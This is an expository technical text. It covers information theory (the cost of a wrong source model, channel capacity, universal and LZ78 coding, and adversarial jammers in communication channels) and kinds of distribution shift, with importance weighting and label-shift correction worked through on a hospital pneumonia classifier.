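The calculation for the drifting source also applies to a trained model. If the model has learned the distribution M, its expected loss is H(P) + KL(P‖M) on text like its training data and H(Q) + KL(Q‖M) in deployment. If a model had learned the binary source perfectly, its loss would rise from 0.469 to 1.103 bits per symbol, or from 0.325 to 0.765 nats, the unit that training software usually reports.

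The entropy of real text is unknown, so a model's loss alone doesn't show how much of it is avoidable. A model with a higher loss on legal contracts than on news may fit contracts badly, or contracts may be less predictable. Training a second model on contracts can give a lower bound on the avoidable part. The second model's expected loss can't be below the entropy of contracts, so if its loss on fresh contracts is 0.2 bits per token lower than the first model's, the first model's KL divergence is at least 0.2 bits per token, apart from sampling error.

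### Sending bits through noise

Compression removes redundancy, and a noisy channel makes the sender put some back. Suppose a channel flips each bit with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Its capacity, the highest rate at which information can get through reliably, is

C = 1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per use

The subtracted term is the entropy of the flips. Shannon uses a channel that carries 1,000 bits per second and gets 1% of them wrong to explain why this term is larger than the flip rate. The true rate is 919 bits per second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the ten expected errors, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong and locating them takes 81 bits per second. At a 50% error rate, the capacity is zero because the output doesn't depend on the input, although subtracting the expected errors would still leave 500 bits per second.

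The noisy-channel theorem states that at any rate below the channel's capacity C, some code makes the probability of error as small as desired, and that no code does so at any rate above C. This is surprising if one knows only repetition, which reduces errors by lowering the rate. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Sending it five times cuts the error rate to 0.9%, but the transmission rate falls to 0.2, and more repetition pushes it towards zero. A good code instead reduces errors by using longer blocks at a fixed rate.

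The proof counts typical sequences again. The flips in n uses of the channel are themselves a binary source with probability 0.1, so the noise almost surely follows one of about 2^(0.469n) patterns. Each codeword can therefore arrive as any of about 2^(0.469n) strings. There are 2ⁿ strings altogether, which leaves room for about 2^(0.531n) codewords whose received versions rarely overlap. Shannon picked the codewords at random and showed that the average error over all such choices goes to zero at any rate below capacity, so at least one good code must exist. (He also conceded that following the proof is generally impractical as a way of building one.)

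Independence matters here because it determines which noise patterns are likely. In another of Shannon's examples, noise acts on blocks of seven bits and flips either none of them or exactly one, with all eight cases equally likely. On average, it flips 12.5% of bits. Independent flips at that rate would give a capacity of 0.456 bits per transmitted bit, but the capacity here is 4/7, or 0.571, because the dependence between flips makes the noise more predictable. Richard Hamming's code reaches this capacity with no errors. If the flips became independent at the same average rate, 21% of blocks would contain two or more flips, and Hamming's code would decode all of those blocks wrongly.

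A wrong channel model does more damage than a wrong source model. Messages from the drifted source took extra bits to encode, but the receiver could still read them. If the flip rate of a channel rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the capacity falls to 0.119, and a long-block code running at a rate of 0.5 loses almost every message. Even when the flip rate is correct, Shannon's guarantee covers only random noise, not adversarial errors.

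### What the theorems need instead of independence

Shannon's theorems also apply to sources that are not i.i.d. The 1948 paper models a source as a Markov process with a finite number of states, and independent symbols are the special case of a single state. Shannon wanted to treat written English, where each letter depends on those before it, and estimated that its structure over stretches of about eight letters makes it roughly 50% redundant. Merhav (2024), in *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory*, says that theorists kept assuming that sources are memoryless and that the encoder and decoder know their probabilities, because both assumptions greatly simplify the analysis.

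For a source with memory, the entropy rate replaces the entropy of one symbol. It is the average surprisal of the next symbol given all the earlier ones. The machine described earlier has two equally common states and keeps its current state with probability 0.95. A code based only on the state frequencies would use 1 bit per step, but the entropy rate is H(0.05) = 0.286 bits. Dependence widened the margin of error for an average loss, but here it allows shorter codes. An i.i.d. model of the machine ignores this dependence and wastes 0.714 bits per step.

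The equipartition property holds well beyond Markov sources. A source is stationary if its statistics don't change over time. It is ergodic if long-run averages along almost every sequence equal the averages over all sequences. By the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, the surprisal per symbol of any stationary ergodic source with a finite alphabet converges to the entropy rate, and the source coding theorem follows as before. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Compressing stationary ergodic sources* credits Shannon with proving this for Markov chains, Brockway McMillan with extending it to all stationary ergodic sources in 1953, and Leo Breiman with proving convergence along almost every sequence.

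The extension was difficult because each symbol's surprisal depends on its whole, growing history. In a Markov chain only a fixed number of recent symbols matter, so the average is of one fixed function shifted along the sequence. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give this as the reason Shannon's original argument was for Markov chains. *A Sandwich Proof of the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman Theorem* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) gives a short proof that avoids the problem by bounding the surprisal per symbol between two averages that do use fixed functions. The upper average comes from an approximation to the source that uses only the last k symbols, and the lower one from conditioning on an infinite past. As k grows, the limit of the upper average falls to that of the lower one.

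### A coin chosen once

The coin drawn from the bag, equally likely to have a bias of 0.3 or 0.9, gives a process that is stationary but not ergodic. As the number of tosses grows, the average surprisal per toss converges to 0.881 bits if the bias is 0.3 and to 0.469 bits if it is 0.9. The entropy rate is the average of these two values, 0.675 bits, so it differs from the long-run surprisal of either coin.

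A fixed-length code with 0.7 bits per toss is above the entropy rate, and for an ergodic source it would almost never fail. Here it fails about half the time, whenever the coin is the 0.3 kind. Shannon covered such "mixed" sources in an appendix: the rate needed is a step function of the share of sequences to be covered. For the bag, it is 0.469 for any share below one half and 0.881 above. (The appendix calls the function decreasing, but this must be a slip, since covering more sequences can't take fewer codewords.)

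Variable-length codes do much better, because the encoder can look at the whole sequence, use one bit to record which kind of coin it was, and then apply the right code. The average is 0.675 bits per toss, plus that one bit. A weaker form of the more general theorem also holds for stationary sources that aren't ergodic. The surprisal per symbol still converges, but to a limit that depends on which component the sequence came from. Gray, in *The Entropy Ergodic Theorem*, credits Patrick Billingsley with this extension.

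Non-ergodicity does the most harm when the source model is learned from data. A million tosses of a 0.9 coin give an excellent estimate of that coin's bias but no evidence that the bag contains another kind. If the next coin drawn were the 0.3 kind, a code built from those tosses would use 2.371 bits per toss, almost two and a half times the 1 bit needed without compression. The user therefore faces a distribution shift between runs, even though the distribution doesn't change within a run.

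### Statistics that keep changing

A nonstationary source may have no entropy rate for a code to approach. Suppose a binary source's probability of emitting a 1 switches between 0.1 and 0.3, and each phase lasts twice as long as the one before. The running average of the entropy per symbol then keeps swinging between about 0.61 and 0.74 bits and never converges. If the encoder and decoder know the schedule, they can switch codes at each change and keep the code length per symbol close to this changing average, since the law of large numbers doesn't require independent terms to share a distribution. If they don't know the schedule, a code fitted to all the data so far can be wrong for an entire phase, which is longer than all earlier phases combined.

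Changes that average out are less harmful. Algoet and Cover also prove the theorem for ergodic sources whose probabilities vary, provided that their long-run averages converge, as they would for a source with a regular weekly cycle. The theorem would also hold if the drift from 0.1 to 0.3 happened once and then stopped, and the surprisal per symbol would converge to the new source's entropy of 0.881 bits. But the theorem applies to surprisal under the source's true probabilities, and a code still built for 0.1 would continue to use an average of 1.103 bits per symbol.

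## Coding for unknown sources and hostile channels

Shannon's theorems assume that sender and receiver know the probabilities of the source and of the channel's errors. Merhav describes how later theorists dropped this assumption in stages. They designed codes for memoryless sources (those with independent symbols) with unknown probabilities, then for Markov sources and all stationary ergodic sources, and finally for a single fixed sequence with no probability model. In compression, not knowing the probabilities adds little to the length of the compressed data. Over a channel, it can reduce the capacity to zero, because an opponent may be choosing the errors.

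### The price of an unknown bias

If neither the encoder nor the decoder knows how often the earlier binary source emits a 1, the encoder can send the number of ones in the sequence, followed by the sequence's index in a list of all sequences with that many ones. For 1,000 symbols, the count takes log₂ 1001 ≈ 10.0 bits. If there are 100 ones, the index takes 464.4 bits, for a total of 474.4. A code built for exactly 10% ones would need 469.0 bits, so not knowing the bias adds 5.4 bits. With 300 ones, the overhead is 4.8 bits compared with a code built for 30% ones, whereas the code built for 10% ones wasted 222 bits per thousand symbols after the source drifted to 30%.

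The 5.4 bits are an example of regret, the number of extra bits a code uses on a sequence compared with the best code in a family, chosen after seeing that sequence. Code length is log loss, so this is also a predictor's regret under log loss. Redundancy is the expected code length minus the source's entropy, and *About Adaptive Coding on Countable Alphabets* (2014) equates it with the KL divergence of the source from the coding distribution.

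Both quantities grow by about ½ log₂ n bits for each unknown parameter, because n symbols determine a bias only to within about 1/√n. An encoder therefore has to specify one of roughly √n distinguishable values, which takes ½ log₂ n bits, and more digits would barely shorten the rest of the message. Sending the exact count takes about log₂ n bits but shortens the index by about ½ log₂ n. For a million symbols with 10% ones, the regret is 10.4 bits, only 5 more than for a thousand.

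The counting code has a regret of 4.7 bits on a sequence of 1,000 binary symbols with 500 ones, and 10.0 bits on one with no ones. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) describes Shtarkov's normalised maximum likelihood code, which has the same regret on every sequence. It gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any member of the family gives it. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret. A formula in *Communication over Individual Channels* (2012) gives a regret of about 5.3 bits for this code on 1,000 binary symbols.

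No code can avoid this redundancy in general. *A Parallel Two-Pass MDL Context Tree Algorithm for Universal Source Coding* (2014) states that, for a source with K unknown parameters, the redundancy is at least about (K/2) log₂ n, except on a set of sequences whose probability vanishes as the length n grows. Redundancy matters most when the source has many parameters and the sequence is short. *Results on the Redundancy of Universal Compression for Finite-Length Sequences* (Beirami and Fekri, 2011) also found it significant for short sequences. If each binary symbol depends on the previous eight, there are 2⁸ = 256 unknown probabilities. The formula then gives a redundancy of about 1,700 bits for a sequence of 10,000 symbols, or 17% of its raw length. For a million symbols, the redundancy is only 0.26% of the raw length. A context tree reduces the number of parameters by using a long history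 only where it helps. One example in the 2014 paper looks back three symbols only when the last two were 0 and then 1, so it needs four probabilities instead of eight.

### Sources that change

The same calculation applies to a source that is stationary between sudden changes. For each change, the encoder uses log₂ n bits to send the position and ½ log₂ n bits to send the new value of each parameter. Each change in a binary source therefore adds about 1.5 log₂ n bits, or 30 bits in a sequence of a million symbols.

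This is usually a bargain. If the share of ones moves from 10% to 30% halfway through a million symbols, a code for the overall average of 20% wastes about 46,800 bits. Even the source whose phases kept doubling in length, which has no entropy rate, is easy to handle in this way. It changes only about 19 times in a million symbols, so describing all the changes takes fewer than 600 bits. (The encoder has to see the whole sequence before it starts.)

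Describing a change in the source is worthwhile only if enough data follow before the next change. If the source switches between 10% and 30% at irregular times about 100 symbols apart, using the right code for each stretch saves about 4.7 bits per stretch. Specifying when each switch occurs takes about 8 bits, so it is better to ignore the switches and use one code based on the average.

### Compressing a sequence that has no source

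The class of all stationary ergodic sources is too large for any redundancy formula like ½ log₂ n to hold across it. *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) cites Shields's paper on this result, "Universal redundancy rates do not exist". A single code can still approach the entropy rate of every such source, but no one rate of convergence holds for all of them.

One code that does so is LZ78, which Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel published in 1978. It cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that has not yet occurred as a phrase. Merhav's example is the word "repeat" written five times with "and" in between. The 42 letters become 21 phrases, and most of the later ones are longer than the first few.

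The first nine letters, "repeatand", give eight phrases: r, e, p, ea, t, a, n, d. The next eighteen letters also give eight: re, pe, at, an, dr, ep, eat, and. The fourth "repeatand" gives only three: rep, eata, nd. The closing "repeat" splits into repe and at.

Each phrase consists of an earlier phrase, possibly empty, and one more letter. The encoder sends the earlier phrase's number and the letter, so "eata" becomes phrase 15 plus "a". (The last phrase repeats an old one only because the text ends there.) On a text this short, the method does worse than a three-bit label for each letter, since the 21 pairs take 137 bits and the labels would take 126. But the phrases keep getting longer, and if the pattern continued for a million letters, it would produce fewer than 4,300 phrases and take less than 0.07 bits per letter.

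LZ78 never estimates a probability, so we need to define what it means for it to compress a particular sequence well. We must compare it with a limited class of encoders, because comparing it with the best possible code for that sequence tells us nothing. As Merhav notes, an encoder can represent any one chosen sequence by the single bit 0 and every other sequence by a 1 followed by the raw data.

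Ziv and Lempel chose finite-state encoders, which read one symbol at a time and remember the past only through which of s states they are in. Let ρₛ(x₁, …, xₙ) be the fewest bits per symbol that any lossless encoder with s states achieves on the first n symbols. The finite-state compressibility of an infinite sequence x is

ρ(x) = lim (s → ∞) lim sup (n → ∞) ρₛ(x₁, …, xₙ)

Taking the sequence length to infinity first, with the number of states fixed, rules out an encoder that just stores the whole sequence.

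Ziv and Lempel showed that, for a sequence of n symbols with c phrases, no encoder with far fewer than n states can use much less than (c log₂ c)/n bits per symbol. LZ78 achieves this rate up to an excess that vanishes as n grows. If the sequence does come from a stationary ergodic source, the rate converges to the entropy rate with probability 1, so LZ78 works at every stage of Merhav's history.

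Merhav points out that LZ78 does not belong to the class it is compared with, because it has to store everything it has read, so the number of states it needs grows exponentially with n. Restarting it on blocks of a fixed length, and then letting that length grow, resolves this mismatch.

The guarantee is also only as strong as the rivals are. Consider the sequence that lists all binary strings of length 1, then all those of length 2, and so on:

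0 1 00 01 10 11 000 001 010 011 …

A few lines of code can print the sequence forever, so its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it) is zero per symbol. Its finite-state compressibility is 1, so no finite-state encoder can compress it at all. LZ78 cuts it into exactly the strings in the list, and after nearly two million symbols (c log₂ c)/n is still 1.13, slightly worse than no compression. This is consistent with Ziv and Lempel's theorem, which guarantees only that LZ78 will match the finite-state encoders. No practical method could compete with all programs, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.

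### When an opponent chooses the noise

For channels, the counterpart of an individual sequence is a sequence of errors with no assigned probabilities. David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian introduced the standard model, the arbitrarily varying channel, in 1960. For each symbol, the channel has an input x, a state s and an output y, which occurs with probability W(y|x, s). An opponent, the jammer, picks the states. Given the states, the remaining noise is independent from symbol to symbol, but the states can follow any pattern. The jammer knows the code, but in the simplest version it is oblivious, meaning it cannot see the transmitted codeword. Chen and Boche (2025), in *Robust Joint Message and State Communication Under Arbitrarily Varying Jamming*, note that the model also covers accidental interference from other transmitters.

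A jammer can prevent reliable communication by imitating the sender. Suppose the channel outputs the sum of the sender's bit and the jammer's bit, so each output is 0, 1 or 2. The jammer picks a message at random and transmits its codeword. The receiver gets the sum of two legitimate codewords and cannot tell which one the sender transmitted, because swapping them leaves the sum unchanged. With many possible messages, every decoder is wrong at least about half the time, however long the blocks, so the capacity is zero.

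The same attack works on any symmetrizable channel. This means that the jammer has a random rule U(s|x) for turning a codeword's symbols into states, such that for all inputs x and x′ and every output y,

Σₛ U(s|x′) W(y|x, s) = Σₛ U(s|x) W(y|x′, s)

The left side is the probability of y when the sender transmits x and the jammer imitates x′. The right side is the same probability with x and x′ swapped.

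The sender and receiver can defeat the imitation by choosing their codebook at random and keeping the choice secret from the jammer, who then no longer knows what a legitimate codeword looks like. In the adding channel, the jammer's best remaining attack is to send fair coin tosses. Half the outputs are then 1, which gives no information about the sender's bit, and the other half reveal the bit, so the capacity rises from zero to 0.5.

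*Sliding Window Adversarial Channels* (Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction in which the shared secret needs only on the order of log n random bits. The sender uses these bits to compute a short hash of the message and embeds the hash in the codeword. The receiver makes a short list of messages that fit the output, then discards those with the wrong hash.

Rudolf Ahlswede used the shortness of the secret to prove that, if nothing limits the jammer's choice of states, the capacity without shared randomness is either zero or equal to the capacity with it. If the capacity without shared randomness is positive, the sender can transmit log n random bits in a negligible part of the block, and the sender and receiver can then use those bits as the secret. Chen and Boche add that when the jammer has a limited budget, the capacity without a secret can be positive but smaller than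 the capacity with one.

### Random errors and worst-case errors

In the worst-case model, the jammer sees the whole codeword and then flips up to a fraction p of the bits in each block. Richard Hamming's work on error correction started from this model. With random errors, as in Shannon's model, the best rate is 1 − H(p), which is 0.531 when 10% of bits are flipped. The best rate for worst-case errors is still unknown.

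To be safe against every pattern of pn flips, any two codewords must differ in more than 2pn places. Otherwise some received string would be within pn flips of both. A simple way to build such a code is to keep picking strings and striking out everything within distance 2pn of each pick. Each pick removes about 2^(nH(2p)) of the 2ⁿ strings, so this gives a rate of at least 1 − H(2p), the Gilbert–Varshamov bound. At p = 10%, this bound is 0.278. An upper bound by Robert McEliece and colleagues gives 0.469 in its simpler form and about 0.461 in a sharper one. Dey, Jaggi and colleagues wrote in *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2012) that improving either bound would be a significant breakthrough.

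When 25% of the bits can be flipped, the worst-case rate is zero, while random errors still allow a rate of 0.189. To correct every such pattern of errors, any two codewords must differ in more than half of their n places. Among M binary strings, at most M²/4 pairs can differ in any one place, so the average distance between two strings is at most (n/2) × M/(M − 1). This average can exceed n/2 by a whole place only if M is at most n/2 + 1. A block of n bits can then carry no more than about log₂ n bits of message, so the rate approaches zero as n grows.

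The gap exists because Shannon's codes fail on a few error patterns, which random noise almost never produces but an informed jammer can choose. Guruswami and Smith (2009), in *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors*, explain that the sender can remove this advantage by permuting the bits in a secret random order and adding a secret random string to them. Once the receiver undoes both steps, the jammer's flips fall in random places. The sender and receiver thereby create the exchangeability that is usually assumed. The achievable rate then returns to 1 − H(p), and the 2012 paper reports that order log n shared secret bits suffice here too.

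### What the jammer can see

In *Codes for Adversaries* (2024), Dey, Jaggi and colleagues argue that the random model is often too optimistic and the worst-case model too pessimistic, for example in autonomous vehicles. Real jammers rarely see a whole codeword before acting. A causal jammer sees each bit as the sender transmits it and must decide at once whether to flip it.

The 2012 paper describes a strategy for such a jammer called "babble-and-push". The jammer first flips bits at random to keep the receiver unsure of the message. It then picks another codeword that fits everything received so far and pushes the rest of the transmission towards it by flipping half of the bits where the two codewords differ. The receiver is left with a word midway between two plausible codewords. Two unrelated codewords differ in about half their bits, so pushing requires flipping about a quarter of the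 remaining bits. A jammer that can flip 25% of all bits can therefore push from the start, which makes the capacity zero.

Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2014), in *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels*, constructed codes that reach the limit set by this attack, which proves that no causal jammer can do better. The sender tosses fresh private coins for each section of the codeword, so a jammer who has already worked out the message still can't predict the next bits. Their formula and the bounds above give the following rates, in message bits per transmitted bit.

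| What the jammer sees | 10% flips | 20% flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same rate as random errors) | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.189 |
| All bits up to and including the current one | 0.527 | 0.176 | 0 |
| The whole codeword | 0.278 to 0.461 | 0.029 to 0.081 | 0 |
| The whole codeword, but not the secret that sender and receiver share | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.189 |

A causal jammer, who sees only past and present bits, does no more harm than random noise if it can flip less than about 8% of the bits. At 10%, it does only slightly more harm than random noise, and much less than a jammer who also sees future bits. At 25%, the two jammers are equally destructive.

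Most of the causal jammer's power comes from seeing the current bit. Chen and colleagues report that the capacity returns to 1 − H(p) if the jammer's view lags by any fixed fraction of the block, whereas looking slightly ahead gains the jammer almost nothing. An even shorter delay matters when the jammer erases bits, leaving gaps that the receiver can see. Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2018) showed in *The benefit of a 1-bit jump-start, and the necessity of stochastic encoding* that a delay of one bit raises the capacity from 1 − 2p to 1 − p, or from 0.5 to 0.75 with 25% erasures. The sender must again use private randomness, because otherwise the earlier bits can reveal the message, and so the next bit.

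In *Quadratically Constrained Myopic Adversarial Channels*, Zhang, Vatedka and colleagues (2018) cite a result for a jammer who sees the entire codeword, but with each bit wrong with probability q. If q is greater than p, the fraction of bits the jammer can flip, the capacity is 1 − H(p), the same as if the jammer saw nothing. They also show that this does not hold in general for channels with continuous signals and power limits. In *The Capacity of Causal Adversarial Channels*, Zhang, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) extend the capacity formula for causal jammers from bit flips to all channels with finite alphabets in which the input and the state determine the output.

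The 2025 work on sliding windows restricts when an oblivious jammer can use its allowance of bit flips. For example, codewords might contain at most 10% ones, perhaps because a 1 uses power, while the jammer may flip 15% of the bits. If these limits apply only to the block as a whole, the jammer can imitate the sender by adding an entire codeword to the transmission, and the capacity is zero. If the limits instead apply to every window of consecutive bits, and the jammer's windows are half as long as the sender's, the sender can pack the ones into half of each window at a density of almost 20%. The jammer can't exceed 15% in any such stretch, so it can't imitate the sender there, and the sender can get a few random bits across to serve as a shared secret. The capacity rises to 0.150, the same as if the sender and receiver had shared a secret from the start. The exact condition for a positive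 rate under such limits remains an open problem.

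## Kinds of distribution shift and what reweighting can correct

Most differences between a training distribution P and a deployment distribution Q have ordinary causes, such as an ageing population or a new scanner, rather than a jammer seeking the most damaging errors. Some of these differences leave part of the distribution unchanged. If we know which part, we can sometimes correct for the rest without collecting new labels.

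### Two ways to split a distribution

The probability of an input x together with a label y factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(y|x) is the probability of the label given the input, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs that belong to a label. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to flag likely pneumonia from a patient's age, symptoms and chest X-ray. The common kinds of shift differ in which factors they change.

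| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The rule from input to label | A retirement village opens nearby. Patients are older, but any given record is as likely to mean pneumonia as before. |
| Label shift | How common each label is | The inputs belonging to each label | Pneumonia triples in winter, but each case looks like a summer case. |
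| Concept shift | The rule from input to label | Possibly the inputs | The hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia. |
| Subpopulation shift | The shares of known groups | Everything within each group | Intensive-care patients go from 5% of cases to half. |
| Loss of support | Q produces inputs that P never does | Possibly everything else | A classifier trained on adults receives children. |

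*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides a separate test for a change in each of the four factors. The names for types of shift are less settled than the formulas. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) count the arrival of a new class as concept shift, for example when a classifier for cats and dogs is given a fox.

Shifts are also easy to misclassify. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit among the causes of covariate shift. But a reading of 39 is nearly freezing in Fahrenheit and very hot in Celsius, so the same input now goes with different labels, and the mix-up is also a concept shift.

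Causal direction gives some guidance about which assumption to make. Covariate shift is plausible when the inputs cause the label. For example, age affects the risk of pneumonia, and the biology behind that doesn't depend on how many old people live nearby. Label shift is plausible when the label causes the inputs, as pneumonia causes fever and a shadow on the X-ray. An infected lung looks much the same however many other people are ill. Subpopulation shift fits naturally with a common cause of the inputs and the label. Being in intensive care affects both a patient's record and the chance of pneumonia, and a referral policy determines how many such patients arrive. Concept shift requires a change in the mechanism or in the definition of the label, and can happen whichever way the causation runs. Causal direction gives little guidance about loss of support, because that depends on who got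 into the training data.

The hospital's records mix causes and effects, so neither covariate shift nor label shift will hold exactly. The two assumptions also conflict, except in special cases such as when the input determines the label. In a winter outbreak, a shadow on an X-ray is more likely to mean pneumonia than it was in summer, so label shift changes P(y|x), which covariate shift assumes stays fixed.

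Subpopulation shift can turn into concept shift if the data don't record which group each example belongs to. Suppose patient records omit smoking, and among patients with the same record, 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have pneumonia. If the share of smokers among these patients rises from 20% to 60%, the probability of pneumonia given that record rises from 14% to 22%, even though the rate within each group stays the same.

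### Importance weighting

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in 2000 and studied the standard correction for it, importance weighting. The derivation multiplies and divides by P. For a model h with loss L(x, y),

R_Q(h) = Σ Q(x, y) L(x, y) = Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x, y)/P(x, y)] × L(x, y)

The last sum is an average over the training distribution, with each example weighted by the ratio in brackets. Under covariate shift Q(y|x) equals P(y|x), so those factors cancel and leave

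w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

This weight doesn't involve the label, so the hospital needs only unlabelled records from deployment to compute it, and can use the labels it already has.

Suppose 95% of the training records come from outpatients and 5% from intensive care, and that in deployment the split is half and half. Each outpatient record gets a weight of 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53, and each intensive-care record gets 0.5/0.05 = 10. If the classifier is wrong on 4% of outpatients and 20% of intensive-care patients, its error rate is 4.8% under P. The weighted average is 12%, which is the correct rate under Q. (This is a subpopulation shift, but including the group in x makes it a covariate shift.)

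With richer inputs, nobody knows P(x) or Q(x), but a second classifier can estimate their ratio. We train it to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an input an 80% chance of coming from deployment, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

### What the weights cost

A few heavily weighted examples dominate the average, which makes it noisier. The effective sample size is approximately

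(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (9,500 × 0.277 + 500 × 100) ≈ 1,900

so the 10,000 records are worth about 1,900 drawn from Q. (The formula assumes that losses vary about equally in the two groups.) The bottleneck is the 500 intensive-care records, which have to stand in for half the deployment population. No number of extra outpatients could raise the effective sample size above 2,000, while another 500 intensive-care records would bring it to about 3,600.

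The loss of effective sample size compounds when many features shift. Suppose a yes-or-no feature holds for half the training records and three-quarters of the deployment records. Reweighting for one such feature reduces 10,000 examples to an effective 8,000. Ten independent features reduce them to about 1,070, and twenty to about 115. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) point out in *Beyond reweighting* that weights of this type are often unstable in practice, and that statisticians have developed variants that penalise extreme weights. These variants match Q less accurately but are less noisy.

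Weighting fails when Q includes cases that have zero probability under P. Suppose 20% of deployment patients are children and the training data contain none. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) has a zero denominator for children, and there are no children's records to weight. If the mix of adults is otherwise the same, every training record gets a weight of 0.8, and the effective sample size is still 10,000, which gives no indication of the problem. With an error rate of 5% on adults, the weighted average is 4%, but the true rate could be anything from 4% to 24%, depending on the error rate on children. The only warning sign is that the weights average 0.8 over the training data when they should average 1, and analysts remove it if they follow the common practice of rescaling the weights to average 1.

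### Weights in networks that fit everything

Weighting the training losses to produce a different model works less reliably than weighting the test losses to correct the measurement of a fixed model's performance. Under covariate shift, the best prediction for each input is the same in both distributions, so a model flexible enough to learn it everywhere does not need weights, given enough data. Weights help a model that is too simple to be right everywhere by making it fit best where deployment inputs are common. *Understanding covariate shift in model performance* found no obvious advantage from reweighting on six data sets for predicting the properties of chemical compounds, although all of them had covariate shift.

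Large neural networks are an extreme case. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most ratios gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and often serves the same purpose, did not. Byrd and Lipton found this perplexing because it made the effect of the weights depend on an apparently unrelated setting.

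Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later supplied a theory based on margins, meaning how far examples lie from the boundary between classes. A simple calculation shows the main idea. Once a network classifies an example correctly with a large margin m, its log loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. Multiplying that by a weight w gives

w e⁻ᵐ = e^(−(m − ln w))

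so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256 ≈ 5.5. If the network can fit all the training data, further training keeps increasing the margins, and a fixed offset of 5.5 matters less and less. The boundary ends up depending on where the examples are and hardly at all on their weights. This also makes the role of L2 regularisation less perplexing, because a penalty on large parameters stops the margins from growing. Stopping the training early does too. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the benefit of weights in training of finite length as depending on how they affect the margin and how well they balance the two distributions.

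### Recovering a new prevalence

Label shift calls for weights of Q(y)/P(y), so the hospital needs to know how common pneumonia has become. It can work this out from unlabelled records, because the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia (the true-positive rate) and 10% of those who don't (the false-positive rate). If the prevalence in deployment is π, the share of patients it flags is

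0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

If the classifier flags 26% of patients, then π = (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20, so a fifth of them have pneumonia. For more than two classes, the two rates are replaced by the confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier assigns each true class to each predicted class. Multiplying the shares of predictions by the inverse of this matrix gives the shares of true classes. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests.

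A weak classifier makes this estimate much noisier, because the formula divides by the difference between the two rates. With 1,000 patients, the estimate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. If the rates were 60% and 40% instead of 90% and 10%, the margin would be about 15 points. If the rates were equal, the share of flagged patients would not depend on prevalence at all.

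The new prevalence changes the model's precision even if nobody retrains it. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. At a prevalence of 10%, 9% of all patients are true positives and 9% are false positives, so precision is 50%. At a prevalence of 1%, 0.9% are true positives and 9.9% are false positives, so precision falls to 8%. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice the change.

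Knowing the prevalence also lets the hospital correct individual predictions. It multiplies the model's odds by the new odds of the disease and divides by the old odds. When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, a predicted probability of 50% becomes 8%, in line with the fall in precision.

All of this depends on P(x|y) staying the same. Suppose prevalence is still 10%, but a new scanner has raised the false-positive rate from 10% to about 19%. The classifier again flags 26% of patients, and the formula again gives a prevalence of 20%, double the true value.

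### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal concept shift

Unlabelled data are draws from Q(x), so two hospitals with the same Q(x) but different Q(y|x) will produce unlabelled records with the same distribution. Any calculation that uses only those records must give the same results, on average, for both. If one hospital has adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia, no one can detect the change even from millions of its records unless they include diagnoses.

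The assumption behind covariate-shift weighting therefore cannot be checked with the data the method needs. A few labels from the new data are often enough to check it. For example, 200 labelled patients will usually be enough to detect a doubling of the error rate from 8% to 16%. Without labels, a change in the inputs is at most a hint that the rule relating inputs to labels may have changed too, and the strength of that hint depends on whether the two tend to change together in practice.

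### Which shifts occur

Research on robustness has concentrated on covariate shift, but in tabular data about people and places, changes in P(y|x) seem to hurt model performance more. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark that tests models trained in one place or year on data from another. The data cover incomes, public health insurance and house moves from the US Census, as well as taxi trips and road accidents.

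They divided each loss of accuracy using a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). The method compares the old and new rules only on inputs that are reasonably common in both places, since no comparison is possible elsewhere. It attributes the loss on these inputs to the changed rule and the rest to the changed inputs. The results for their best tree-based models varied widely.

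| Task | Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older people (constructed by resampling) | 11.2 | 0% |

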